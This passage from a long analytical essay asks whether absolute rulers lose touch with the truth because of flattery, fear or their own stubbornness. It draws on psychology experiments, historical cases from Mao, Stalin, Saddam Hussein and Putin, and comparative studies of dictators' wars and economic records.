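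If the syndrome does appear in office and fade afterward, that is real evidence that power caused it, since a man who had always been arrogant should stay arrogant in retirement. But the evidence comes mostly from the public record and from biographies, whose authors usually know how the story ended. Biographers tend to call a prime minister bold when he overrules his advisers and wins, but the same behaviour looks like a symptom if he loses. It is also much easier to see that a leader ignores advice while he is running a country than after he retires, so the syndrome could seem to fade even if he hadn't changed.

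The diagnosis can't explain why powerful people stop listening, either, because not listening is one of the signs used to make it. Only someone with substantial power can have the syndrome, so we can't compare how common it is among leaders and everyone else. Owen and Davidson may well be describing something real, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of it power caused.

Their suggested remedies don't depend on settling this question. The British Psychological Society reports that they put most hope in term limits and holding leaders accountable, and also value a leader's ability to be laughed at.

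### From a laboratory to a throne

Writing for two or five minutes is a very weak imitation of ruling for thirty years, so the experiments don't show whether the effects of real power are stronger or weaker. They might be much stronger, because a ruler's confidence has time to build up. They might also be weaker, because people get used to almost anything, and someone who has been king since he was twelve may not find it exciting.

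Power and confidence might go together because confident people seek power. See and colleagues addressed this objection in their experiments by dividing people into groups at random, so the powerful group didn't start with more naturally confident people. The objection still applies to their workplace survey, and even more to dictators, since cautious people seldom attempt coups.

Whether a dictator was always overconfident or became so in office affects which remedies might help. Term limits would do little about a man who was overconfident on his first day. Hereditary kings are a useful comparison because they didn't have to fight for their thrones. If they listened as badly as men who seized power, ambition would be a less likely explanation. But people flatter heirs from childhood, as Carneades said of princes and their riding lessons, so the comparison still wouldn't isolate the effect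 of power.

Power can also be good for judgment. See and colleagues point out that earlier research had found powerful people more creative, more focused and less inclined to conform. In one experiment, after others had praised a boring task, powerful people were more willing to say it was boring. They also pay closer attention to information relevant to their goals. Recent reviews lean towards a similar view, that power makes people pursue their existing goals more energetically. See and colleagues recognised that this might lead powerful people to take more advice, since advice helps them get things right, but they found the opposite.

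Listening less to everyone could protect a ruler if most of his advisers were misleading him, but it would also make it harder for an honest minister to correct him.

### How much needs no courtier?

See's figures allow a rough comparison between a ruler who listens badly and a minister who reports badly. Take a king who thinks that his enemy has 20,000 soldiers when the true number is 40,000. An honest minister tells him 40,000, and a frightened one tells him 25,000. With the weights from the experiment with coins, the king ends up believing one of these numbers:

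| | Honest minister | Frightened minister |
|---|---|---|
| King listens like the people who wrote about meals (0.26) | 25,200 | 21,300 |
| King listens like the people who wrote about power (0.19) | 23,800 | 20,950 |

If the minister is honest, feeling powerful adds 1,400 soldiers to the error in the king's estimate. If the king listens like an ordinary person, the minister's fear adds 3,900. When the minister is frightened, feeling powerful adds only 350, because the advice the king ignores contains less of the truth.

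The minister's figure is invented, and a braver minister would have done less harm. The result also depends on how much weight the king gives to advice. With the weights from Tost's experiment with coins, a king who felt powerful would be 9,800 soldiers further from the truth than one who felt powerless, even with an honest minister. On those figures, feeling powerful could mislead a king as much as a frightened court could.

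Repeated reports over time make a bigger difference than any single report. Suppose the honest minister keeps repeating his figure, and the king moves 19% of the remaining way towards it each time. After ten reports the king believes 37,600, compared with 39,000 for a king who moves 26% each time. The poorer listener is still approaching the minister's figure, only more slowly, though the delay could be fatal if he has to decide about a war this week. If all his ministers say 25,000, his estimate will never rise above 25,000, however well he listens.

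This assumes that the king gives every report at least some weight. An average weight of 0.19 can include people who give advice no weight at all, as many of Tost's participants did, and repeating honest reports would not move a king like that. Still, See's evidence suggests that power by itself would make most rulers slow to correct their mistakes. It usually wouldn't keep them badly wrong for years unless the people around them also contributed.

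A ruler may also discourage advice by the way he behaves in meetings. Tost, Gino and Larrick, in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, report that formal leaders who feel powerful talk more, so their teams communicate less and perform worse. Many Co-Authors lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all three of those studies as well, so the finding needs the same caution. If the finding is right, a king who feels powerful could talk so much that he silences even ministers who are neither frightened nor ambitious.

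## What happened in the best-documented catastrophes?

Historians can sometimes distinguish the effects of flattery and fear from those of a ruler's own stubbornness by comparing what his subordinates knew with what he heard and then did. The evidence is fairly good for Mao, Stalin and Saddam Hussein, because researchers have read some of their governments' papers, but it is thin for Vladimir Putin. All four made terrible mistakes, so their cases can show how rulers come to misjudge things but not how often they do.

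### Mao and the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China from a poor farming country into an industrial power within a few years. The government merged the country's farms into about 26,500 communes and moved tens of millions of peasants out of farming, many of them to make iron and steel. The state was the only legal buyer of grain, so it decided how much food each village kept.

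The famine that followed killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, according to estimates cited in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). The demographer Ansley Coale gave the lowest figure and the historian Frank Dikötter the highest. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) estimates deaths above the average rate for 1955–57 at about 4 million in 1959 and 10 million in 1960, the worst year.

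Local officials knew the harvests were bad. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever figures would please their local leaders, but to keep the real ones in case Beijing asked.

Fan and colleagues tested what provincial leaders knew without relying on what they said. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, but provincial leaders decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages. After 1958, Beijing mostly couldn't see those sales. By 1959, provincial leaders were selling back more grain where the famine was worse, but Beijing didn't start taking less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

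Villagers knew even more, and some wrote to Mao. Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, reviews a collection of party documents that includes six cases of local authorities intercepting such letters. One county party secretary in Guizhou had the police hold back a hundred letters. In Shizhu County, Sichuan, some people walked to other counties to post their complaints.

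Mao instead heard about extraordinary harvests. In June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan claimed a wheat crop of about 1.5 kilograms per square metre, roughly ten times the country's average grain yield. Other places soon claimed even more, and in September officials in Guangdong reported 45 kilograms of rice per square metre, nearly 300 times the average. All 22 provinces in Fan's data overstated their 1958 harvests. Shandong's leaders reported four times the real figure, Sichuan's reported twice, and Jilin's, who exaggerated least, reported 13% too much.

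*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) traces how the official figure for that harvest shrank. Fan and colleagues add an estimate that Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, gave Mao in November 1958.

| Figure for the 1958 grain harvest | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Forecast during 1958 | 525 |
| Tan's estimate for Mao | 425, or 375 at worst |
| Official claim | 375 |
| Official revision, August 1959 | 250 |
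| Official revision, 1979 | 200 |

The 1957 harvest had been 195 million tonnes, so the Great Leap harvest was at most 5 million tonnes larger. An and colleagues suspect that even the final figure is partly a guess. But *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962), a study written abroad, estimated the Great Leap harvest at 210 million tonnes, far closer to the truth than any figure Mao received.

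Tan's estimate already allowed for exaggeration, because Mao's circle knew that officials were inflating their figures. But even the worst case they could imagine was nearly double the real harvest. Like Chandra's informed listener, they knew they were hearing flattery but not how much. They also had few ways to find out. There was no legal market for grain, so nobody could see its price rise. The newspapers were full of record harvests, and when leaders toured the provinces, local officials staged what they saw.

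Some of the truth did reach the party's leaders. In April 1958, before most of the false claims, the party's central office circulated a summary of telephone reports that described hunger and starvation in 16 provinces. That autumn Mao was seriously concerned to learn that 40,000 people had starved in Yunnan, and the next spring he worried about 25 million people at risk. In a letter of April 1959, printed in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he told officials to report exactly what they had harvested and said that many false statements came from "pressure from above".

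Mao had applied much of that pressure himself. In 1958 he had made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, the leaders who ran economic planning, confess to excessive caution. The party had also removed the cautious leader of Henan province, and Mao had promoted an enthusiast, Ke Qingshi, to the Politburo, the party's top committee.

In July 1959 the leadership met at the mountain resort of Lushan to discuss what had gone wrong. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long private letter criticising the haste of the campaign and the false reports of high yields. He did not mention famine. Mao circulated Peng's letter (1959) among the other leaders and replied to it in front of them on 23 July.

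Mao's reply, *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), begins like a model of how a ruler should take criticism. He told his colleagues to listen to bad words as well as good ones. He took the main responsibility for the steel campaign, which he called a great catastrophe, and rejected the idea that nobody could contradict the Chairman. But he described the country's shortages as a temporary lack of vegetables, soap and hair-grips. He said he had learned to listen for a week or two "and then counter-attack", and he warned the waverers that they were only thirty kilometres away from the rightists, meaning enemies of the revolution.

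Peng lost all his posts. In September he wrote a letter thanking Mao for educating him, which also appears in the *Selected Works*.

In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi, Mao's second-in-command, told a conference of 7,000 officials that much of Peng's letter was factually correct, and that a Politburo member did nothing wrong by writing to the Chairman. But he said the purge was still necessary because Peng had led a secret clique with foreign connections, and Mao interrupted to agree. Schoenhals and Stone (1990), who think several of the charges were probably false, translate this passage in *More Edited Records* from a Red Guard pamphlet, because the editors of Liu's official works cut it. The Second Emperor of Qin had similarly dismissed Li Si's warning by deciding that Li Si was a traitor.

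Liu also complained that Peng had sat through four earlier conferences without saying anything. Peng had some reason to keep quiet, and other officials had more after Lushan. The party labelled about 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959–60, and later admitted it was wrong about 70% of them. Officials who had reported imaginary grain now had to produce it, so they beat their subordinates and villagers to make them reveal hidden stores. One commune secretary in Shizhu announced that any official who refused to join the beatings was a rightist.

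Meanwhile the government was acting on the false figures. Its leaders thought they had more grain than they could store, so they let the area sown with grain shrink by 13% between 1957 and 1959. They raised the state's grain collection from 46 to 64 million tonnes, and exported more grain in 1959 than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. The 1959 harvest fell by 15%. The grain left in the countryside dropped from 273 kilograms per person in 1957 to 193 in 1959.

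In March 1959 Mao had told a party conference that the peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop. The state took 64 million tonnes of grain from the 1959 harvest. That was 24% of the official harvest of 270 million tonnes, well within Mao's limit, but about 38% of the real harvest of about 170 million tonnes. The comparison is rough because Mao didn't say whether his limit included grain that the state sold back to villages. After those sales, the state kept about 28% of the real harvest.

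In October 1960 Mao was shocked by a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where hunger and violence had killed more than a million people. He blamed local officials and class enemies, but he also ordered investigations and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu spent two months in his home province of Hunan in early 1961 and learned how bad the famine was. The government then collected less grain, imported 5.8 million tonnes, and sent millions of workers back to farms. According to Fan and colleagues, about 2 million people died of the famine in 1961, far fewer than in 1960, even though villages kept less grain per person on average than in either of the two previous years.

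### Did Mao not know, or not care?

Mao's ignorance is only one possible reason why the state took so much grain. Meng and colleagues blame rigid quotas, which planners set in advance from past harvests. Suppose one province normally grows 400 kilograms of grain per person and another grows 280, and planners mean to leave each with 250. They take 150 from the richer province and 30 from the poorer one. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the quotas stay the same, the richer province keeps 170 kilograms per person and the poorer one 194. This would explain why Meng and colleagues found that death rates during the famine were higher where people grew more food. They estimate that rigid quotas account for 32–43% of the deaths.

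Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas were not normally so rigid. When floods ruined the harvest in Hubei in 1954, Beijing cut the province's quota by almost a quarter and sent in grain. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, Beijing generally took less from provinces where output had fallen more. That suggests planners could adjust when they knew about a bad harvest. The two explanations overlap, since Meng and colleagues think the quotas were rigid partly because political tensions made communication difficult.

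A more damning explanation is that Mao knew and carried on. Its best-known defender, Dikötter, argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (2010) that Mao received many reports of starvation and pressed for more grain. At the March 1959 conference, Mao said that when there wasn't enough food, it was better to let half the people die so that the others could eat their fill. Bernstein thinks this was hyperbole, like Mao's casual remarks about losing half of humanity in a nuclear war, because much smaller numbers of deaths alarmed Mao at other times. Bernstein adds that subordinates may have taken Mao literally.

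Fan's test doesn't settle what Beijing knew. The test relies on where Beijing sent grain, but a government that knew about the famine and didn't care would have sent it to the same places. The cut in land sown with grain is better evidence. Even a callous ruler who wanted grain to feed factory workers and to export would have had no reason to plant less of it, unless he believed there was plenty. But the leaders planned that cut in 1958, so it shows only what they believed before Lushan.

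An and colleagues built a model that helps separate a planner's judgment from his aims. In one version, the planner wrongly believes that collective farming has raised productivity by 40%, when it has lowered it by 5%. In another, he becomes less patient for industrial growth. In both versions he moves workers off the land and takes too much grain, and hungry peasants then grow even less. So we can't tell from the collapse of the harvest alone whether the planner was mistaken or had changed his priorities. The collapse is much worse when he has both faults. But An and colleagues point out that the rush to industrialise would have looked impossible to anyone who knew the real productivity of the farms.

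Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), seems to give the most convincing account. In late 1958 Mao learned that his policies were starving people, said that political pressure on officials was a major cause, and demanded improvements. After the quarrel with Peng, he revived the same policies and pressure. He should have known what would follow, and Bernstein calls this wilful. Mao's ignorance in 1960 was probably real, but he had caused much of it by punishing the people who might have told him the truth.

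Mao didn't do all the damage himself. In 1960, under his leadership, the death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui but 12.3 in Shaanxi. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) accepts that the zeal of the party's leaders contributed significantly to the deaths, but rejects the view that they were squarely responsible.

### Stalin before the German invasion

Soviet intelligence did its job far better in 1941 than the Chinese statistical service did in 1959. In December 1940, Hitler ordered preparations to invade the Soviet Union, and Soviet agents began learning of them within weeks. By June, border commanders could see the German divisions gathering, and German aircraft were regularly photographing Soviet territory. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, had sent warnings, and so had Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German Air Ministry who belonged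 to an anti-Nazi group in Berlin.

Much of this reached Stalin, though often with a comforting interpretation. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, sent him a long report that included a fairly accurate outline of the German plan. Golikov concluded that Germany would most likely attack only after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it. He told Stalin to treat talk of war that spring as disinformation from the British, or perhaps from the Germans. Golikov hid nothing, but his conclusions matched what Stalin already thought and so made it easy for him to set the warning aside.

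Stalin also received less welcome reports. In mid-June the state security chief, Vsevolod Merkulov, sent him Schulze-Boysen's message that Germany had finished its preparations and could attack at any time. Stalin wrote an obscene note on the report and called the source a "disinformer".

Golikov knew that Stalin's secret police had shot several of his predecessors as intelligence chief during the purges of the late 1930s. Ivan Proskurov, the blunt airman who held the job just before him, lost it in 1940. The police arrested Proskurov within days of the German attack and shot him that October. Golikov survived and eventually became a marshal. The men advising Stalin on defence had also seen him shoot or imprison much of the army's high command, including their own superiors.

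In the two weeks before the invasion, the defence minister, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of staff, Georgy Zhukov, asked to bring the border troops to full readiness. Stalin refused because he was afraid of provoking Germany. On 14 June the Soviet news agency announced that rumours of a German attack had no foundation. Stalin approved an alert late on 21 June but still ordered commanders not to respond to provocations, and the alert reached many units too late. The Germans attacked before dawn, destroyed about 1,200 Soviet aircraft on the first day, and had taken more than three million prisoners by the end of the year.

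The best case for Stalin is that he was sorting through contradictory evidence and guessed wrong. Gabriel Gorodetsky argues this in *Grand Delusion* (1999). Churchill had warned Stalin in April, but Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and badly wanted the Soviet Union in the war. Britain had a motive to send the warning whether or not Hitler was planning to attack, so the warning was weak evidence. German officials deliberately spread false explanations for the troop movements, and several predicted invasion dates passed without an attack. Stalin also had a sensible reason to think that Hitler would avoid a two-front war, and he expected an ultimatum before any attack. He also remembered that in 1914 one country's mobilisation had led to another's.

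This explains his doubts in April well, but it explains June less well, because by then the warnings came from many sources with different motives. Schulze-Boysen, for example, was risking his life and had no stake in British policy. Stalin's theory had also become very hard to disprove, since he could read each new report as a more elaborate provocation. Golikov, his frightened intelligence chief, made this worse by giving him expert reasons to keep believing it. But a braver chief might not have changed Stalin's mind, given how Stalin treated Merkulov's report.

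### Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion

After American-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein, the US military captured a huge number of Iraqi documents and questioned dozens of his senior officers and officials. Kevin Woods and his colleagues used this material for the Iraqi Perspectives Project, whose main report appeared in 2006. Few dictatorships have left so much evidence about what a ruler's own generals thought while he was in power.

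The more capable generals knew their army could not stop the Americans. Years of sanctions had left it short of spare parts, and soldiers had little realistic training. Officials in the weapons industry knew that many of their research projects were making no progress.

The Military Industrial Commission, which ran arms development, kept telling Saddam it was making progress on new weapons that didn't work or barely existed. Commanders sent him misleading reports of high morale and readiness. Officials who inspected one another's work had little reason to expose lies, because they were usually telling similar ones. Some senior Iraqis even seem to have believed that Iraq still had secret chemical or biological weapons, though it had destroyed its stocks in the 1990s.

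Several officials who spoke to the project traced this dishonesty to a cabinet meeting in 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly. Saddam asked his ministers for frank advice. Riyadh Ibrahim, the health minister, suggested that he step down temporarily and return once there was peace. Saddam had him killed and, according to the officials, sent Ibrahim's body back to his wife in pieces. The other ministers then agreed that Saddam should stay. Ministers could still remember Ibrahim's death twenty years later, so Saddam didn't need to kill anyone else to keep them quiet.

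By 2003 an officer could sometimes disagree with Saddam without being killed. In December 2002 the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, received a new plan to defend Baghdad from behind a series of rings around the city. Raad al-Hamdani, one of its corps commanders, thought the plan made no military sense. His superiors ended the discussion by telling him that Saddam had already approved it.

Saddam seems to have expected France and Russia to prevent a war, partly because of their business interests in Iraq. He thought that if the Americans did attack, they would mostly bomb and would not accept the casualties needed to take Baghdad. He worried more about a coup or another Shia uprising like the one in 1991, so he kept capable units away from the capital and was reluctant to destroy bridges his troops might need to put down a revolt. In early April, with American forces already close to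 Baghdad, headquarters told al-Hamdani that the advance from the south was a feint and that the real attack would come from the west. He protested but had to move his troops anyway.

There are two good reasons to doubt that flattery was the main cause. First, Saddam's expectations had some basis in experience, since the Americans had stopped well short of Baghdad in 1991, and in 1998 they had bombed for four days and left. Second, he faced a dilemma about weapons that even a perfectly informed ruler might have felt. He wanted the United Nations to believe that he had disarmed, but he told his American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak he was.

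The witnesses were defeated generals talking to the army that had just beaten them, so they also had a motive to blame Saddam and portray him as a deluded dictator who never listened. The captured documents support part of their story, especially their claim that reports about weapons were inflated. Their accounts of wise officers warning Saddam and being dismissed deserve more suspicion.

### Putin before the invasion of Ukraine

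The Russian archives for February 2022 are closed, so most accounts of Putin's decision to invade Ukraine rest on leaks, public events and inference. Even Egorov and Sonin, whose theory the invasion is supposed to illustrate, call the evidence of botched intelligence and decision-making anecdotal.

Some Russians with military experience predicted trouble in print. About three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who had worked on the general staff, wrote that there would be no quick victory and that Ukrainians would not welcome Russian troops. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, published an open letter against a war around the same time. Nobody has shown that Putin read either piece. Egorov and Sonin, citing other researchers, say that he ignored both public and private advice from military and foreign-policy experts unless it fully supported the war.

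Journalists and Western officials have reported that Russia's intelligence services gave Putin a far too hopeful picture of how Ukrainians would react to an invasion. In a commentary for CEPA, a think tank, Elisabeth Braw repeats this and adds that a senior intelligence officer spent time in Moscow's Lefortovo prison. If that is true, Putin may have felt that his spies had misled him, or he may have needed somebody to blame. Without seeing the services' assessments, nobody can tell whether they lied, made an honest mistake, or gave warnings that Putin disregarded.

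Putin seems to have consulted very few people before invading Ukraine. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that even Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, learned of the invasion only hours beforehand. During the pandemic Putin had spent long periods in isolation, and visitors had to quarantine before meeting him.

The public has seen one important meeting, which Russian television broadcast on 21 February, three days before the invasion. Putin called members of his Security Council to a lectern one at a time and asked whether they supported recognising two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, began to stammer, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said that he supported the regions joining Russia, and Putin told him that this wasn't the question. Nobody was asked on camera about a full invasion. The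 meeting is good evidence that senior officials were nervous about contradicting Putin in public, but poor evidence about the advice he got in private, because everyone was performing for an audience.

Commentators have filled the gaps with theory. Brian Klaas's essay *Vladimir Putin Has Fallen Into the Dictator Trap*, republished by Portside, argues that dictators hear only from sycophants and end up believing their own propaganda. He wrote it within weeks of the invasion and reasoned mainly from how dictatorships usually work. He may well be right about Putin, but because his explanation rests mainly on the theory, we can't use Putin's decision as independent evidence for it.

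The strongest rival explanation is that Putin made the same mistake as well-informed people elsewhere. American intelligence predicted the invasion correctly, but many American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, and they had no reason to flatter Putin. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 with hardly any fighting. Sycophants may have made him more confident, but he could have reached the same view of Ukraine's army without them.

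He may also have wanted Ukraine more than outsiders supposed. He kept fighting long after he had clearly failed to take Kyiv, which suggests that he would accept very heavy losses. But this doesn't prove that he would have started the war if he had foreseen them. Once he had invaded, retreat might have endangered his hold on power, whereas deciding not to invade in February would have harmed him much less.

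### Where each ruler lost the truth

A ruler can lose the truth at several points at once, but in each of these cases one seems to have mattered most.

| Ruler | Main point of loss | Would accurate beliefs have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Mao | Officials changed it on the way | Very probably in 1958, less clearly after Lushan |
| Stalin | He received it and dismissed it | Almost certainly |
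| Saddam | Officials changed it on the way | Perhaps, but he had few good options |
| Putin | People who might have objected had no part in the decision (tentative) | Unknown |

Stalin made the clearest error of judgment. He wanted to avoid war in 1941, or at least to be ready for it, and refusing to alert his troops served neither aim. With the same aims but a different belief about what the Germans were doing, he would have acted differently on 21 June.

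Mao's error in 1958 was also mainly one of judgment. He planned to grow less grain because he thought he had too much. His aims mattered more after Lushan, when he put the campaign and his own authority ahead of finding out what the campaign was doing to the peasants, although he had been told enough to know that he should ask.

Saddam misjudged the Americans, but he made guarding against a coup a higher priority than guarding against an invasion because he wanted above all to stay in power. Better reports from his weapons industry would not have changed that, but they might have persuaded him to open every site to inspectors much earlier, or to accept exile. The American government might still have invaded even if he had cooperated fully.

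The available evidence doesn't show how difficult Putin expected the war to be. If he expected to take Kyiv in a few days with few losses, his mistake was largely one of judgment. If he received an honest estimate and invaded anyway, the decision came from his aims.

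## Do absolute rulers really misjudge more than others?

People study the judgment of Mao, Stalin, Saddam and Putin because of their mistakes, so these cases can't show that dictators misjudge more often than other leaders. To find out whether unchecked power makes error more common, we need to select rulers without regard to their failures and compare them with leaders who have less power.

Hindsight also makes failed gambles look like delusions. Suppose a ruler has 20 senior advisers, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of warning him against any war he proposes, good idea or bad. He will then hear at least one warning before about 88% of his wars. If he loses, a historian can usually find an adviser who warned him, but could have found one just as easily if he had won. Many of Hitler's generals doubted that his attack on France in 1940 would succeed, but it did, and few people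 cite it as a case of a deluded ruler ignoring his experts. We can learn little from warnings before a defeat unless we know how often rulers hear similar warnings before a victory.

### Who gets the blame

Witnesses have their own reasons for saying that a ruler didn't know. Russians have a phrase, "good tsar, bad boyars", for the belief that the ruler deserves credit for what goes well, while his officials do the harm without his knowledge. The boyars were nobles who served as the tsar's officials. Peasants dealt with them but hardly ever saw the tsar, whom the authorities presented as kind.

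In January 1905 a priest, Georgy Gapon, led a march to the Winter Palace to tell Nicholas II about his officials' misdeeds, and soldiers fired on the crowd. The belief that the ruler didn't know about such wrongs continued after the tsars. Victims of Stalin's purges wrote to him in the hope that he would correct the mistake once he heard of it. Germans had a similar saying about Hitler, "if the Führer knew".

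This uses the theory of epistemic isolation to excuse the ruler, by assuming that he means well and blaming the people around him for whatever goes wrong. It is also a fairly safe way to complain. When Yevgeny Prigozhin led his mercenaries towards Moscow in 2023, he claimed that generals and oligarchs had manipulated Putin into invading Ukraine, so he could condemn the war without quite condemning Putin. The researcher Natalia Mamontova argues that most Russians no longer fully believe in the good tsar, but say they do out of fear or to put pressure on local officials.

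Defeated officials tend to tell the opposite story, in which sensible advisers warned a ruler who wouldn't listen. Saddam's generals said this to the Americans, and many German generals said it about Hitler in their memoirs. Papers written before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence than either story. Even if they show that courtiers lied, a ruler who promoted the liars and punished everyone else is still to blame.

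### Wars started and lost

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared dictators with each other and with democratic leaders. She sorted the dictators by whether other members of the regime could remove them, and by whether soldiers or civilians were in charge. She calls a regime a machine if a civilian leader answers to other civilians, as in the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, and a junta if an officer answers to other officers. Leaders who answer to nobody are bosses if they are civilians, like Stalin, and strongmen if they come from the army.

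Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) summarise the book's results in their review, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. Bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than democracies or machines to start military disputes with other countries, and significantly more likely to lose. Machines started disputes about as often as democracies did and were just as likely to win, so dictatorship alone doesn't seem to lead to more disputes or more defeats. Juntas started more disputes than machines did but weren't significantly more likely to lose.

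Weeks also found that leaders who answered to nobody were far more likely to stay in office after a defeat. That could explain their record without any misjudgment.

Imagine two leaders who each get 100 opportunities to start a war, with their chances of winning spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Both judge those chances perfectly and value victory at 2. The first would lose office after a defeat, so he values defeat at −6 and fights only when his chance of winning is above 75%. The second would keep his office, so he values defeat at −2 and fights whenever his chance is above 50%.

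| | Wars started | Wars lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who would lose office | 25 | about 3 | 12.5% |
| Leader who would keep office | 50 | about 12 | 25% |

The second leader starts twice as many wars and loses twice as large a share of them. He is never wrong about his chances, so better advice wouldn't have stopped him.

In *Jessica Weeks*, a profile by her university, the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Weeks says that dictators like Saddam and Stalin do badly because nobody helps them decide or holds them accountable. A ruler without help probably misjudges his chances, while one who isn't held accountable may judge them well and fight anyway. Either problem would lead rulers to start more wars and lose more of them, so we can't tell how much each matters by counting wars.

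Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers, points out that accountability can also push leaders into war. A leader about to lose power may rationally gamble on a war he will probably lose, because victory might save him and defeat would leave him little worse off. Goemans also objects that Weeks counts every pair of countries again each year, which makes her results look more certain than they are.

Another reviewer, Alexander Downes, questions whether some of Weeks's strongmen were in control. Weeks classes Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt as a strongman in 1967, when he provoked a war with Israel and lost it in six days. But Downes cites the political scientist Risa Brooks, who describes Nasser as struggling for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Amer kept Nasser from learning what was happening inside the army and sent troops into Sinai without consulting him. The intelligence agencies,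 which Amer controlled, were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little about Israel. If Brooks is right, Nasser was badly informed because he had too little power over his army.

### How leaders organise their advice

Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) looks more directly at information, classifying how leaders in 152 countries organised their national security advice between 1946 and 2015. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025) describes three common arrangements. In an integrated system, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers deliberate together and check each other's claims. In a siloed system, each department reports to the leader separately, so nobody challenges its version. In a fragmented system, the leader largely leaves the departments out, and they have little reason to gather good information.

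Leaders with integrated systems achieved their aims in international crises more often than others. For Mastro, the most important result of Jost's statistical analysis is that these arrangements are a better predictor of how leaders handle crises than whether the country is a democracy.

Jost's case studies include leaders who changed their systems. Mao allowed open discussion during the 1962 Taiwan Strait crisis. He then cut himself off from his officials during the Cultural Revolution and miscalculated in the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was not a dictator, but he sidelined his defence experts before escalating the border dispute that led to war with China in 1962. India later set up a National Security Council, which Jost credits with helping it avoid mistakes in a crisis with Pakistan in 2001–02. Comparing a leader or country with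 itself removes some of the differences between countries, though much else changed in India over those forty years.

Jost (2024), in *Introduction*, explains that leaders give up integrated systems, despite how well these work, because the institutions that provide the best information also give officials the power to punish leaders. Well-informed officials can embarrass a leader in public or help to depose him. This resembles the loyalty-competence trade-off, except that the danger comes from whole departments as well as from a single treacherous adviser.

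The same explanation weakens the evidence, because leaders choose their own systems. A leader who fears his officials may already be in political trouble, which might make him fail in a crisis no matter what they told him. Countries allied with the United States were also more likely to have integrated systems, and such an ally presumably helps in a crisis.

Mastro raises the problem of hindsight too. Jost's case studies suggest that leaders could have avoided mistakes by using what their officials already knew. But officials often had incomplete information and disagreed about what it meant, and leaders can misread even accurate reports to fit what they already believe. Still, Jost's results are probably the best comparative evidence that being cut off from advice leads to failure, because Jost measured how leaders got their information as well as how much power they had.

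### When a ruler dies

Economic growth is a much cruder measure of judgment than success in a crisis, but researchers have growth figures for nearly every country. However, rulers often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after a ruler leaves may have little to do with him.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, at times unrelated to the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times in the same countries.

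After the deaths of autocrats, the variance of changes in economic growth was 62% higher than it would otherwise have been. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. Jones and Olken calculate that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points a year to growth. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for those who ruled without political parties or a legislature.

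But growth fell after a leader's death about as often as it rose, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken took Acton's sentence about power corrupting to suggest that rulers get worse over time. If long rule damaged a ruler's judgment enough to hurt the economy, growth should tend to recover when he died. They found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted the change in growth.

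This is evidence against steady decline, though not very strong. Fifty-seven deaths is a small sample, and a new ruler may inherit the old one's courtiers. The average of zero also doesn't show that autocrats do as well as democrats, because an autocrat's successor is often another autocrat.

In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' effects on growth, including those of leaders who didn't die in office. Of 646 leaders who had served at least three years, only 44 had an effect that could be distinguished from zero. The standard deviation of leaders' effects was 1.35 percentage points in autocracies and countries in transition and 1.04 in established democracies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published version, *Leader value added* (2025), concludes that leaders of non-democracies are "not much more likely" to stand out as good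 or bad for growth.

They also show how misleading it can be to judge leaders in hindsight by economic growth. In their simulations, when one leader's average growth was a percentage point higher than another's, his real contribution was typically only 0.18 points higher. Luck and the country's other circumstances accounted for the rest. Assuming that all leaders were equally good would produce smaller errors, on average, than judging them by growth during their time in office.

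Whether a ruler holds power personally may matter more than whether the country is an autocracy. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates dictators who hold power personally, like Mobutu in Zaire, from those constrained by institutions such as a ruling party. Between 1961 and 2010, economic growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in the constrained autocracies and 1.37% in the personal ones. A country that grows one point a year faster ends up 64% richer after fifty years.

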